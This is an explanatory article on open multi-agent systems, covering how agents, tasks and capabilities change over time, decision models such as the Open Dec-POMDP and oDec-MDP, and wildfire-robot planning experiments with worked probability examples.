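# Open multi-agent systems: planning, cooperation and coalition formation when agents join and leave

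## What an open multi-agent system is

A multi-agent system is a group of decision-makers, usually computer programs or robots, that act in a shared environment and affect one another's results. The system is open if the set of agents, the set of tasks or the agents' abilities change while it runs, and closed if all three stay fixed. An agent's best action usually depends on what the others do, so an agent in an open system first has to work out who the others are.

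Researchers often illustrate this with robots that fight wildfires. Each robot carries a limited amount of suppressant, such as water or chemicals, and has to leave to refill when it runs out. Some fires are so large that several robots must attack them at once. Smoke hides the robots from one another, and they may have no working radio link. A robot beside a large fire with half a tank left should spray if its neighbours are still there. If they have gone to refill, its suppressant will be wasted, and it would do better to wait or turn to a smaller fire. Eck, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Scalable Decision-Theoretic Planning in Open and Typed Multiagent Systems*, explain that an agent therefore has to predict whether its neighbours are present before it can predict what they will do.

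### Agents, tasks and types

The usual definitions come from OASYS (short for open agent systems), a research project at the University of Georgia, the University of Nebraska-Lincoln and Oberlin College.

*Agent openness* means that agents enter or leave the system, either permanently (turnover) or temporarily (absence). The difference affects what the remaining agents should do. When a firefighting robot leaves to refill, waiting for it may be worthwhile because it will soon be back. If the fire has wrecked the robot, the others may have to abandon a blaze they cannot put out without it.

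Whether a system has agent openness depends partly on what the modeller decides to track. An agent can be counted as absent without going anywhere. OASYS counts a ride-sharing driver as absent when the car is full, because a driver with no free seat cannot compete for new passengers. However, the project's competition lists ride-sharing under task openness alone.

Open systems also differ in whether strangers can join or only members of a known population come and go. Much of the planning work, including that of Eck and colleagues, covers only known populations, where the uncertainty is about which members are present. When strangers can join, their abilities and aims are unknown, and so is the number of agents that might take part. A method that copes well with robots leaving to refill may therefore be no help when a new squad arrives.

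*Task openness* means that tasks appear or disappear while the agents are working. For example, fires spread to new areas and existing ones go out. This changes what an agent can do as well as what it should do, since "fight the fire to the north" is an option only while there is a fire to the north. OASYS points out that most earlier methods assume a fixed set of actions.

*Type openness* means that an agent stays but its abilities, preferences or goals change. The effect on the team can look just like that of agent openness. For example, a team gains firefighting power if a helicopter replaces a ground robot, which is agent openness, or if the ground robot gets a bigger tank, which is type openness. OASYS describes this third form as less well understood than the other two. Some papers call it frame openness, where a frame is an agent's set of capabilities and preferences. *Second MOASEI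 Competition at AAMAS'2026* (Patino, Billings and colleagues, 2026) describes a bonus wildfire track built around it, in which the robots' tank capacity and range vary over time. The track received no entries.

### The wildfire rules and the vocabulary of decisions

*Individual Planning in Open and Typed Agent Systems* (Chandrasekaran, Eck and colleagues, 2016) introduced the version of the wildfire problem that later work uses. Two to five robots stand on a small grid of forest. Every location has a fire intensity from 0 (no fire) to 4 (burnt out), and a robot can spray only a fire that is directly or diagonally next to it. The weakest robots lower a fire's intensity by one per step and the strongest by three. Each robot's tank is full, half full or empty, and it drops from one level to the next partly by chance.

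Eck and colleagues enlarged the problem to up to 50 robots, some on the ground and some helicopters that are twice as effective. They also made cooperation necessary by having fires shrink only when enough robots fight them together. Refilling takes two steps on average. A more recent version is part of the MOASEI (Methods for Open Agent Systems Evaluation Initiative) competition, which the OASYS researchers help run. *Inaugural MOASEI Competition at AAMAS'2025* (Patino, Redder and colleagues, 2025) sets out its rules.

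| | Chandrasekaran and colleagues | Eck and colleagues | Patino and colleagues (2025 rules) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it takes to fight a fire | Any robot in reach lowers the intensity by 1, 2 or 3 | At least 10, 20 or 30 robots together for a small, large or huge fire | A set number of robots for each fire |
| Reward | 1 per step for each location not on fire | 20, 40 or 60, shared, for putting out a small, large or huge fire | 2 to the power of the number of robots required, for each fire put out |
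| Penalty | 100 for acting while refilling or for fighting a fire that does not exist | The same 100, plus a shared penalty of 1 when a location burns out | 1 for each fire that burns out |

Under the 2025 rules, three robots that put out a three-robot fire together earn the team 8. If each had put out a single-robot fire instead, the team would have earned 6. The rules therefore favour joint work on big fires, if enough robots are there to do it.

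These rules illustrate the terms of decision theory. The *state* is everything about the situation that affects what happens next, here the location and intensity of each fire and the position and remaining suppressant of each robot. An *action* is something an agent can do at a given step, here spraying a particular fire or doing nothing (written "noop" in the papers, for "no operation"). Once all the agents have acted, the state changes, partly by chance, and each agent receives a *reward*, a number that scores the step.

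Agents care about later rewards too, but usually less. A *discount factor*, written γ and lying between 0 and 1, sets how much less. The agent tries to maximise the expected value of

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on. Suppose that γ is 0.9 and a group of robots must choose between a small fire worth 20 now and a large fire worth 40 once reinforcements return. Six steps from now the large fire is worth 40 × 0.9⁶, or about 21.3, and seven steps from now about 19.1. Waiting pays if the larger group will have the fire out within six steps and not otherwise, so everything turns on a forecast of when absent robots will be back.

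A *policy* is a rule that maps what an agent knows to what it does. A robot cannot see how full its neighbours' tanks are, so its policy cannot simply list an action for each state of the world. This is called *partial observability*. The robot instead acts on a *belief*, a probability distribution over the things it cannot observe. For example, it might assign a probability of 0.7 to its neighbour being present. The robot updates its belief with each new observation. If a fire that two robots should be shrinking stays just as fierce, it is more likely that the neighbour has left.

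An agent can arrive at a policy by *planning* or by *learning*. In planning, it already has a description of how actions change the state and what rewards follow, and it computes a good policy from that description. In learning, it improves its policy by trying actions and observing the results. Openness disrupts both. When an agent leaves, a planner may have to recompute its plan or abandon a task that the remaining agents cannot complete, and a learner's experience may be out of date because it was gained with a different team.

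### How the definition developed

The idea began in software engineering. *Software architecture attributes of multi-agent systems* (Shehory, 2001) described openness as the ability to add agents beyond those a system starts with. Other writers also counted departures, and some included the "evolution" of agents, meaning that agents gain or lose capabilities.

*Modularity and Openness in Modeling Multi-Agent Systems* (Jamroga, Męski and Szreter, 2013) turns openness from a yes-or-no property into a quantity. It defines a system's *degree of openness* as the smallest number of changes to the rest of the model needed for it to behave as intended again after an agent is added or removed. A lower degree means a more open system, and a perfectly open system scores 0.

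Jamroga and colleagues use the dining cryptographers as their test case. In this puzzle, n diners want to find out whether one of them or their employer has paid the bill, without revealing which diner paid. If every pair of diners communicates over a private channel, adding one more diner takes 10n + 54 changes. With a broadcast channel, it takes 54 changes regardless of the number of diners. In a third version, the diners pair up with neighbours on their own before the protocol starts, and adding a diner takes no changes. Jamroga and colleagues consider the drop from 54 to 0 more important than it looks, because if any changes are needed, somebody has to devise a correct procedure for letting newcomers in.

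This measures the designer's burden, not the agent's. When a firefighting robot drives off to refill, nobody has to rewrite its neighbour's program, so the departure adds little or no burden by this measure, even though the neighbour still does not know that the robot has gone.

Rates of change better describe the problem an agent faces. Jumadinova, Dasgupta and Soh used two openness parameters, one for agents and one for tasks, in *Strategic Capability-Learning for Improved Multiagent Collaboration in Ad Hoc Environments* (2013). In *Considering Agent and Task Openness in Ad Hoc Team Formation* (2015), Chen, Chen and colleagues defined agent openness as the rate at which previously unknown agents arrive while known ones leave, and task openness as the rate at which unseen tasks arrive. Their simulated agents could join a team either for the immediate reward or for the chance to learn from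 a skilled teammate. High agent openness favours learning now, because that teammate may be gone next time, while high task openness favours taking the reward, because a new skill may never be needed.

Over more than 20,000 simulation runs, strategies that took openness into account did much better than the others. However, the agents knew both rates exactly, which Chen and colleagues concede is not ideal. And when agents and tasks were both more open, the best strategy gave three-quarters of the weight to immediate rewards and a quarter to learning, whatever the rates.

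By 2016, one line of papers had considered agent openness together with task openness, and Chandrasekaran and colleagues had considered it together with type openness. Eck, Soh and Doshi (2023) combined all three in *Decision Making in Open Multiagent Systems*, and the competition reports follow their division. *A generic model for representing openness in multi-agent systems* (Hattab and Lejouad Chaari, 2021) divides openness differently. It groups changes in tasks, roles and abilities as "functional" openness, and includes a kind that the three-way division leaves out, which concerns the norms and protocols through which agents communicate.

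For a long time, few researchers studied open systems. *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2017) surveys methods that use part of an interaction's history to predict something about another agent, such as its next action or its goal. Almost all the work it covers assumes a closed system, in which the number of agents stays constant and all agents start at the same time. The survey cites three exceptions, including work by Chandrasekaran and colleagues, and lists open systems among nine unsolved problems. The field has since gained a shared benchmark, but participation is still low. Eleven teams registered for the first MOASEI competition and four submitted entries. In 2026, eight registered and one submitted, according to Patino and colleagues.

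### Two prediction problems

An agent in an open system has to predict which agents will be present and which of them will choose to work together.

The first problem concerns the *active set*, the agents present at a given moment. This set is definite even if nobody can observe it. The second concerns *coalitions*, groups of agents that choose to act together. Which coalitions form depends on the agents' choices, and those choices depend on one another. Robots that share a reward have the same goal, so they mostly need to settle who fights which fire. Employees or ride-sharing drivers have their own interests and may leave one group for a better offer. Cooperative game theory studies which groupings could survive such offers.

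If each of ten agents can be present or absent, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible active sets. Even when all ten are present, they can group themselves in 115,975 ways. Each way is a *coalition structure*, a division of all the agents into separate coalitions, where an agent on its own counts as a coalition of one. Three agents have five coalition structures: all together, all apart, and three in which two agents pair up and the third is alone. These totals are the Bell numbers, which grow fast as the number of agents increases.

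If we also don't know which of the ten agents are present, we have to add up the coalition structures of every possible active set. Let B(k) be the number of ways to divide k agents into coalitions, and C(10, k) the number of ways to choose which k of the ten are present. The total is the sum of C(10, k) × B(k) for k from 0 to 10, or 678,570. This equals B(11), because we can add an imaginary eleventh agent and count any agent in its group as absent. Each way of dividing the eleven then matches exactly one combination of who is present and how they are grouped.

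These figures count possibilities, but a problem with many possibilities is not always hard. If the ten agents are interchangeable, only the sizes of the groups matter. There are then 11 possible numbers of agents present, 42 ways to split ten agents into groups, and 139 ways if the number present is also unknown. Wildfire robots of the same kind come close to this because, as Eck and colleagues observe, it matters how many of them spray a fire, not which ones. Where identities do matter, the number of states grows quickly. If a robot adds a separate present-or-absent variable to the state for each of 40 neighbours, it multiplies the number of states by 2⁴⁰, which is more than a trillion.

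## How a changing set of agents is written into a decision model

Standard decision models use a fixed list of agents, but researchers have found several ways to let it vary. An example with two robots and one fire shows how these approaches differ.

Robot 1 always stays beside the fire, while robot 2 comes and goes. The fire is either burning or out. If both robots spray it, it goes out with probability 0.8, but one robot spraying alone has no effect. Each time robot 2 sprays, it has a 0.25 chance of emptying its tank and leaving to refill. If it is present but idle, it uses no suppressant and stays. Once away, it has a 0.5 chance of returning at each step, so it is gone for two steps on average.

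### An absent agent as one that does nothing

Chandrasekaran and colleagues' method changes the model least. Every agent's list of actions includes doing nothing. When robot 1 concludes that robot 2 has left, it replaces the actions it expected from robot 2 with "no op" until it has reason to think that robot 2 is back. The rest of the model can stay the same. If the model already covers an idle robot, it also covers a missing one, because robot 2 contributes nothing in either case.

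The drawback of this convenience, which Chandrasekaran and colleagues mention in a footnote, is that an absent agent looks exactly like one that has decided not to act. Suppose robot 1 sprays and the fire keeps burning. This is equally likely whether robot 2 is idle or gone, so seeing it doesn't help robot 1 tell which. Robot 1 needs to know before it can decide whether to wait, because an idle robot 2 will certainly be there at the next step and could start spraying at once, while an absent one has only an even chance of being back.

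Robot 1 can sometimes infer whether robot 2 is present by considering what robot 2 would do if it were there. If a robot in that position would surely spray and robot 1 sees no spraying, robot 2 is absent. This inference is unreliable when a neighbour might sensibly hold back, perhaps to save suppressant for a bigger fire. Chandrasekaran and colleagues therefore also include in the state whatever makes a neighbour leave, such as its suppressant level, so that robot 1 can hold a belief about it.

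### A presence variable for each neighbour

A planner can also record presence directly by adding to the state a *presence variable* for each neighbour, with the value present or absent. The small case then has four states, because the fire is burning or out and robot 2 is present or absent. If robot 1 sprays, and robot 2 sprays whenever it is present, the probabilities of the next state are as follows, assuming that the fire going out and the tank running dry are independent.

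| State now | Burning, robot 2 present | Burning, robot 2 absent | Out, robot 2 present | Out, robot 2 absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burning, robot 2 present | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Burning, robot 2 absent | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose robot 1 believes with probability 0.7 that robot 2 is present. The fire then has a 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 chance of going out. The chance that robot 2 will be present at the next step is 0.7 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.675.

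These figures rest on the assumption that robot 2 sprays when it can. In practice, robot 1 also has to predict whether robot 2 will spray. Chandrasekaran and colleagues and Eck and colleagues both handle this with I-POMDP-Lite, a framework Hoang and Low introduced in 2013. It is a variant of the I-POMDP (interactive partially observable Markov decision process) that takes less computation. An I-POMDP describes one agent that plans for itself while holding models of how the others reason. In I-POMDP-Lite, the model of a neighbour is a small decision problem, which is easier to solve because the neighbour is assumed to see the state perfectly. The solution is a policy, which the agent uses to predict what the neighbour will do in each state.

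Since the neighbour also predicts what others will do, the chain of predictions has to end at some level. A level-0 agent picks its actions at random, a level-1 agent responds to level-0 agents, and so on. The choice of level can matter as much as the belief about which agents are present. If robot 1 treats robot 2 as a level-0 agent that either sprays or does nothing, the chance of putting out the fire falls from 0.56 to 0.28.

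Each presence variable doubles the number of states, so n neighbours multiply it by 2ⁿ. Eck and colleagues avoid this by moving each presence variable out of the shared state and into the planner's model of that neighbour. Each extra neighbour then adds one small model, so the problem grows linearly with the number of agents.

If the planner makes this saving by keeping only a separate probability for each neighbour, it loses information about which neighbours tend to be present together. Suppose that a fire needs two helpers and each is present half the time. Both are there a quarter of the time if they come and go independently, half the time if they always travel together, and never if they take turns. The separate probabilities are the same in all three cases. The difference matters in practice because robots that empty their tanks on the same fire may well be away together.

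### The team's problem: the Open Dec-POMDP

So far robot 1 has been planning for itself. The main alternative is to plan for the whole team with a Dec-POMDP (decentralised partially observable Markov decision process). The agents share one reward, and each receives its own partial observations. The solution is a set of policies, one per agent, chosen together to maximise the expected total reward.

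In the standard definition of a Dec-POMDP, set out in *TANDEM* (Saleh Abadi, Eck and Soh, 2026), each agent acts only on its own history of actions and observations. Eck and colleagues overstate the requirement when they say that a Dec-POMDP assumes everyone's actions and observations are communicated or observed, which is one reason they prefer I-POMDP-Lite for wildfires. The agents do need a common plan made beforehand, however, and robots from different fire services may not have one.

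Cohen, Dibangoye and Mouaddib opened up this model in *Open Decentralized POMDPs* (2017). As Saleh Abadi and colleagues restate it, an Open Dec-POMDP is the tuple

⟨N, ℐ, S, A, O, φ, r, b₀, T⟩

with these components:

- N is the population, a list of all n agents that could ever take part.
- ℐ is the collection of possible active sets, each of them a subset of N. (The papers call an active set a "coalition".)
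- S is the set of states.
- A and O hold each agent's possible actions and observations.
- φ is the dynamics model, which governs how everything changes.
- r is the shared reward, which depends on the state and on what the active agents do.
- b₀ is the initial belief about the state and the active set together.
- T is the number of steps to plan for.

An ordinary Dec-POMDP has one function for changes of state and another for observations. The open version merges them and adds the active set:

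φ(s′, o′, I′ | s, I, a)

This is the probability that the next state is s′, the next active set is I′ and its members observe o′, given that the agents in the current active set I took the joint action a in state s. A single random draw from φ determines both which agents enter or leave and what happens to the fire.

In the two-robot example, N is {1, 2}, the possible active sets are {1, 2} and {1}, and the state is only the condition of the fire. If both robots spray, φ gives a probability of 0.6 that the fire goes out and both remain, and 0.2 that it goes out and robot 2 leaves, as in the table above. An absent robot no longer needs a "no op" placeholder, so when robot 2 is away, the joint action contains only robot 1's action.

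Observation probabilities also depend on which robots are present. Suppose each robot present sees the fire's true condition with probability 0.9, independently of the other. The probability that the fire goes out, both robots stay and both see that it is out is 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.486. The probability that the fire goes out, robot 2 leaves and robot 1 sees that it is out is 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18, with only one factor of 0.9 because only robot 1 is present to observe.

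The planner that uses presence variables computes a policy only for robot 1, so it needs an assumption about how robot 2 reasons. The Open Dec-POMDP planner computes policies for both robots, so it can set in advance that robot 2 sprays whenever it is present. This settles whether the answer is 0.56 or 0.28, although robot 1 is still unsure whether robot 2 is present.

Saleh Abadi and colleagues specify that an agent's observation history pauses when it leaves and resumes when it returns. If robot 2 is present at steps 1 and 2, away at steps 3 and 4, and back at step 5, it has three observations, while robot 1, which was present throughout, has five. Unless the observations include a clock, robot 2 has no record of how long it was gone. Its policy then has to treat a return after two steps like a return after twenty, although the fire may have changed far more in the longer gap.

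Later papers describe the 2017 model in slightly different ways. *MARS-RA* (2026), which concerns how to divide credit among cooperating agents, lists a discount factor and no initial belief, whereas Saleh Abadi and colleagues use an undiscounted sum of rewards. A disagreement about departures matters more. Sengadu Suresh, Romeres and colleagues, in *Open Human-Robot Collaboration Systems (OHRCS)*, object that the next active set depends solely on the previous one, which they call unrealistic. But in the general form of φ, which *MARS-RA* and *TANDEM* both give, it can depend on the state and the actions as well. Their objection fits only a special case, in which φ splits into

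P(I′ | I) × P(s′, o′ | s, I, a, I′).

Under that restriction, a robot with an empty tank would be no more likely to leave than one with a full tank. *Submodular Policy Learning for Distributed Task Allocation in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) makes an assumption of this kind, taking arrivals and departures to be independent of the agents' policies and of changes in the state. Agents in such a model have no reason to plan to keep a teammate in the field, because nothing they do affects whether it stays.

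### Adding tasks: the TAO-Dec-POMDP

The Open Dec-POMDP covers agent openness alone. Saleh Abadi and colleagues extend it in *TANDEM*, a paper that is mainly about a training method, to a "task- and agent-open" version, the TAO-Dec-POMDP:

⟨N, ℐ, K, S, A, A⁺, O⁺, φ, r, b₀, T⟩

The new set K lists every task that could arise. Tasks do not act or observe, so they need no equivalent of ℐ and can be part of the state. Each state is a pair (x, Kᵗ), where Kᵗ is the set of tasks present at step t and x is everything else. The dynamics φ add and remove tasks such as fires in the same way as they change the rest of the state.

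Earlier wildfire models could already do that, since they could represent an absent fire as one with intensity 0. The new element is A⁺, which maps each state to the actions an agent can take in it. A robot can spray a fire only while the fire exists, but it can always do nothing, so its set of available actions is never empty. Chandrasekaran and colleagues had kept every action available and relied on a penalty to deter the impossible ones.

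An agent needs to know which actions it can choose from, so the extended observations O⁺ include the list of currently available actions. Saleh Abadi and colleagues assume that this list is always accurate, even when the rest of the observation is noisy. This is a strong assumption because the list can reveal what the noise hides. In the small case, each robot misreads the fire one time in ten, but its list includes "spray" only if the fire is burning, so it can check the list and ignore its faulty sensor. A real robot looking through smoke would not have such a list.

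The TAO-Dec-POMDP is narrower than its parent model in that agents have no action for leaving. An agent leaves only when its state forces it to, as when a firefighter runs out of suppressant. Saleh Abadi and colleagues describe this restriction as a choice to suit their test problems, and their training method does not depend on it.

### Joining on request: the oDec-MDP

People who work with robots do not come and go like that. A worker on a factory floor may come over when a robot asks for help, and go back to other work afterwards. For such cases Sengadu Suresh, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *Open Human-Robot Collaboration using Decentralized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define the oDec-MDP (open decentralised Markov decision process):

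⟨Ag, C, S, A, Γ, T, R, ρ⟩

Ag is a finite set of agents, and C assigns an ID to every non-empty team, so three agents can form seven teams. S and A contain the states and joint actions of each team, R is the team's common reward, and ρ is the starting distribution over states and teams. Each agent fully observes its own local state, and the local states together make up the whole state, so less information is hidden than in a Dec-POMDP.

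The model updates the team first, then the state. Γ(c, a, c′) gives the probability that team c becomes team c′ after joint action a. T then gives the next state, using one function if the team is unchanged and another if it has changed. Because Γ depends on the action, an agent can deliberately bring in help, and the experiments include a "CallAgent" action for this.

In one simulated experiment, a robot and a human assemble a table. The robot can position the parts alone but needs the human for the screws. Sengadu Suresh and colleagues compared policies learned with the open model to policies learned with a closed one, where the human is present from start to finish. With the open model, the human was present for 13.2 steps instead of 16.3, but the whole job took 19.6 steps instead of 16.3. The average reward, which includes a penalty for the human's time, rose from 1.74 to 4.06. The gain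 was smaller in a firefighting test with up to three agents, who were active for a combined 29.9 steps per episode with the open model and 31.0 with the closed one.

The team transition Γ depends on the action but not on the state. It can therefore express the small case, where every spray carries the same 0.25 risk of departure, but not a robot that leaves because its gauge has reached empty. The printed function for a step on which the team changes omits the joint action, although the accompanying diagram includes it. Without the action, what happens to the fire on that step could not depend on whether anyone had sprayed.

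*Power Indices for Team Reformation Planning Under Uncertainty* (Cohen and Mouaddib, 2019) uses a Team-POMDP, in which the planner selects a team from a pool of agents at every step, so the active set is entirely the planner's decision.

### Rebuilding the game: TaO-MG and TaAgO-MG

All the team models above give the agents one shared reward. A *Markov game* gives each agent its own, so it can also describe competitors. Anil and colleagues extended it to changing tasks in 2025, and Saleh Abadi, Soh and colleagues (2026), in *PLATO*, restate the result, the task-open Markov game (TaO-MG), as

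⟨M, X, Ψ⟩

Here M is an ordinary Markov game, X is the collection of current tasks, and Ψ is a *generator function*. Whenever the tasks change, Ψ takes the previous game and produces a new one, with new states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards. The set of agents stays fixed.

*PLATO* adds the agents to obtain the task-and-agent-open Markov game (TaAgO-MG), ⟨M, X, N, Ψ⟩, where N is now the changing set of agents. The generator no longer modifies the previous step's game. It starts each time from the base game M and the current sets:

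Mᵗ = Ψ(M, Xᵗ, Nᵗ)

Suppose a second fire breaks out. The generator adds "suppress the new fire" to the actions of every robot present. If robot 2 then runs dry and leaves, the generator deletes it from the state and drops its reward function. It also produces new transition probabilities, under which the first fire cannot go out, because robot 1 is now alone.

The generator determines what the game becomes once the sets have changed, but no component of the tuple gives the probability of each change. A learning agent can do without these probabilities because it experiences arrivals and departures in a simulator. A planner deciding whether to wait for robot 2 would need a source outside the tuple for the 0.5 probability that the robot returns.

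### Why a list of agents shuts out strangers

The models give different answers to four practical questions.

| Model | Is leaving chosen or forced? | Can strangers join? | Are tasks open? | Who plans? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-POMDP-Lite with "no op" or presence variables | Forced, for example by an empty tank | No | Fires come and go, but the list of actions is fixed | One agent |
| Open Dec-POMDP | Either | No | No | The whole team |
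| TAO-Dec-POMDP | Forced | No | Yes, from a fixed list | The whole team |
| oDec-MDP | Depends on the team's actions | No | No | The whole team |
| TaO-MG | Nobody leaves | No | Yes | Each agent, for its own reward |
| TaAgO-MG | Forced in the wildfire version | Yes, if the generator covers their kind | Yes | Each agent, for its own reward |

The third column repeats "no" because these models begin with a list of everyone who might take part. Suppose robot 2 is away refilling when robot 3 arrives from another fire service and helps robot 1 spray the fire, which goes out. Robot 1's model allows only two active sets, {1, 2} and {1}. The fire could not have gone out under {1}, so robot 1 wrongly concludes, with certainty, that robot 2 was there.

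More evidence will not correct the mistake. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each hypothesis by how well it predicts the evidence, and the active set {1, 3} has no prior probability. Presence variables fail too, because the planner has no variable for robot 3.

A designer could add, say, ten blank places to the list for robots not yet met, which multiplies the number of possible active sets by 1,024. The designer must also specify each blank's actions, observations and effects on the fire before φ can assign it any probabilities. The model can then include up to ten unknown robots, but only of known kinds, so a designer who thought only of ground robots could not use a blank for a helicopter.

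Saleh Abadi and colleagues object in *PLATO* that such padding sets artificial bounds, and the TaAgO-MG does remove the limit on the number of agents. But the generator still has to produce a newcomer's actions and its effect on everything else, so someone must already have specified what such an agent can do. The *PLATO* learning method also describes every agent by the same fixed set of features. If a newcomer's most important ability is not among them, the other agents will see it as lacking that ability.

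## Working out who is present and who is about to leave

In the simpler of two methods that Chandrasekaran and colleagues proposed in 2016, a robot that cannot see its partner uses the fire they are both fighting to infer whether the partner is still there. The planner keeps predicting the partner's actions as if nothing had changed, compares the fire it expected with the fire it observes, and corrects its belief about the partner when the two differ. The researchers call this post hoc reasoning because the correction comes after the partner has left. Their other method forecasts the departure. Later work also lets the robots report their own condition to one another.

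### Inferring an absence from the fire

Suppose that on each step a fire shrinks with probability 0.8 if robots 1 and 2 both spray it, and with probability 0.2 if robot 1 sprays alone. Robot 2 sprays whenever it is there. Robot 1 starts out 90% sure that robot 2 is present, sprays, and sees that the fire has not shrunk. By Bayes' rule, its belief becomes

P(present | no shrinkage) = (0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8) = 0.18 / 0.26 ≈ 0.69

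Later steps are quicker to compute using odds. The odds that robot 2 is present start at 9 to 1, and each failure divides them by four, because a failure is four times as likely when robot 2 is away.

| Failures so far | Belief that robot 2 is present | Probability that the next step fails too |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.26 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 0.12 | 0.73 |

The right-hand column shows a pattern that Chandrasekaran and colleagues point out. A departure first appears as a surprise, here an event to which the planner had given a probability of only 0.26. As belief shifts towards absence, the planner comes to expect further failures. When robot 2 returns, the surprise is that the fire shrinks. The odds that robot 2 is present rise by a factor of four, and robot 1 begins to suspect that it has help again.

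Any planner that models its neighbours and updates its beliefs can use this method, but it is slow. Robot 1 sprays twice without effect before absence becomes the more likely explanation, and by then robot 2 may be on its way back. The table also assumes that robot 2 is either present the whole time or away the whole time. In the two-robot case of the previous section, robot 2 instead leaves with probability 0.25 after each spray and returns with probability 0.5 at each step. Robot 1's belief that robot 2 was present is then about 0.69, 0.34 and 0.26 after one, two and three failures, and it never drops below 0.24 however many sprays fail. At that point robot 1 is three-quarters sure that robot 2 was away on the last step, yet still gives it a 0.56 chance of being there on the next. The failures are evidence about where robot 2 was, so to decide what to do next robot 1 also needs to know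 how quickly robot 2 leaves and returns.

A robot that acts on its belief that a partner has left can also miss the evidence that the partner has returned. In Chandrasekaran and colleagues' example of a returning partner, the first robot notices the return because it has kept fighting the same fire. If it had moved to another fire, and the old one had been too big for a single robot, it would have seen no change when the partner came back.

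With several neighbours, robot 1 may learn that somebody has left without learning who. Suppose there is also a robot 3, and the fire shrinks with probability 0.8 if all three spray it and 0.2 otherwise. Robot 1 starts out 90% sure that each neighbour is present, independently of the other. After three failures it is about 94% sure that at least one of them is missing, but it gives each only a 49% chance of being missing. With more failures, the first figure approaches 100% and the second approaches 53%. This matters if robots 2 and 3 can reach different fires, because robot 1 has to choose its next target without knowing which of them is left to help. To tell which is more likely to be missing, it needs information that differs between them, for example that robot 3 has been spraying for longer and so may be closer to empty.

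### Forecasting a departure from the state of the tank

The robots leave when their tanks run dry, so a planner that can track a neighbour's tank can predict when that neighbour will leave. Chandrasekaran and colleagues assume that robot 1 knows robot 2's policy, including the rule that it leaves when empty. Robot 1 usually does not know how fast the tank empties, and their second method learns this rate.

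Robot 1 learns by counting. After a spray, a full tank may still be full, have dropped to half, or be empty. Robot 1 begins with one imaginary observation of each outcome. Suppose it then gathers data on 20 such sprays, and the tank is still full after 15 and half full after 5. The counts are now 16, 6 and 1, so the estimated probabilities are 16/23, 6/23 and 1/23, or about 0.70, 0.26 and 0.04. The counts define a *Dirichlet distribution*, a probability distribution over the possible sets of rates. It is convenient because updating it with Bayes' rule only requires adding one to the count of the observed outcome. As the counts grow, the estimates approach the true rates and become less uncertain.

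The planner then includes the counts in the state, so when it looks several steps ahead, it predicts how its own estimates might change as well as how the fire might. It can therefore work out whether to use a few steps to learn about a neighbour's tank or to act on its current estimates.

This makes the problem much larger, because the planner needs a count for every pair of tank levels and every joint action. With three levels and two robots that have three actions each, there are 3 × 3 × 9 = 81 counts. Since each count can grow without limit, there are infinitely many states. Chandrasekaran and colleagues adapt an earlier result for single agents and cap the counts. They set the cap high enough that applying it once changes the value of a policy by at most a chosen amount ε. The error can recur at every step, but later errors are discounted, so the total is at most ε + γε + γ²ε + … = ε/(1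 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. With a discount factor of 0.9, this bound is ten times ε.

In the experiments, each agent learned the rates beforehand by taking random actions in a simulator for 30 trials of 100 steps, then used them to plan. The results therefore don't show how well a robot could learn an unfamiliar agent's behavior during a fire.

The after-the-fact agents also made a forecast, but an uninformed one that treated every change in a neighbour's tank as equally likely. This can be badly wrong. Suppose each spray has a 25% chance of lowering the tank by one level. A robot that starts full then has a 6% chance of running dry within two sprays. An agent that considers all three levels equally likely after every spray puts the chance at 56%, so it expects its partners to leave far more often than they do.

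### Six wildfire tests

Chandrasekaran and colleagues compared the two methods in six configurations, each with three fires, and ran each configuration 30 times for 100 steps. The table gives the whole team's average discounted reward. The last column compares how often the two kinds of agent saved suppressant by doing nothing when they could have fought a fire.

| Configuration | Prediction | After the fact | Heuristic | Holding back, prediction relative to after the fact |
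|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Two equal robots, each with a fire of its own and one shared fire | 16.6 | 15.0 | 5.7 | 1.2 to 1.6 times |
| 2. The same, with the fires side by side so that they spread | 14.7 | 14.7 | 7.5 | 1.2 to 1.6 times |
| 3. As 2, with one robot twice as strong | 27.5 | 26.2 | 11.5 | 1.2 to 1.6 times |
| 4. As 2, with a third robot | 49.6 | 44.3 | 26.4 | 2.2 times |
| 5. Three robots of strengths 1, 2 and 3 on a larger grid | 49.3 | 48.7 | 25.4 | 20 times |
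| 6. Five robots of strengths 1, 1, 2, 3 and 3 on the largest grid | 103.7 | 87.5 | 56.0 | 28 times |

Prediction helps most clearly in configuration 6, where the difference of 16 points is far larger than the margins of error (2.9 and 1.4). The fires there had an average intensity of 1.03 with prediction, 1.22 with after-the-fact inference and 1.68 with the heuristic. When no robot acted, the average was 3.96, which is almost completely burnt out. Prediction also does better in configuration 4, but in the other configurations the rewards are too close to tell apart. Chandrasekaran and colleagues report a statistically significant difference in fire intensity in every configuration except the second. That is puzzling for configuration 5, where the averages are 1.361 and 1.374, each with a margin of error of 0.038.

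They attribute the gains to patience, since an agent that can predict when its partner will be back saves its suppressant for a joint attack. That fits configuration 6 well. In configuration 5, however, the predicting agents held back 20 times as often as the after-the-fact agents and gained almost nothing. One of the robots there can put out a fire by itself, so its neighbours had less reason to save suppressant for joint attacks. Ratios like these can also look large simply because the after-the-fact agents hardly ever held back.

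When few robots were available, prediction also made agents more likely to fight their own separate fires, by a factor of 2.85 in configuration 1 and 1.13 in configuration 3. In configuration 2, where the fires spread too fast for a lone weak robot to handle, agents with and without prediction fought only the shared fire.

Chandrasekaran and colleagues write in their abstract that their approach clearly improves on earlier methods that disregard openness, but none of their baselines is a planner that ignores openness. In one baseline, heuristic agents picked a burning fire at random if they had suppressant and otherwise did nothing. In another, agents chose actions at random and scored between −380 and −1,273, largely because of the penalty of 100 for impossible actions. In the last, no agent acted.

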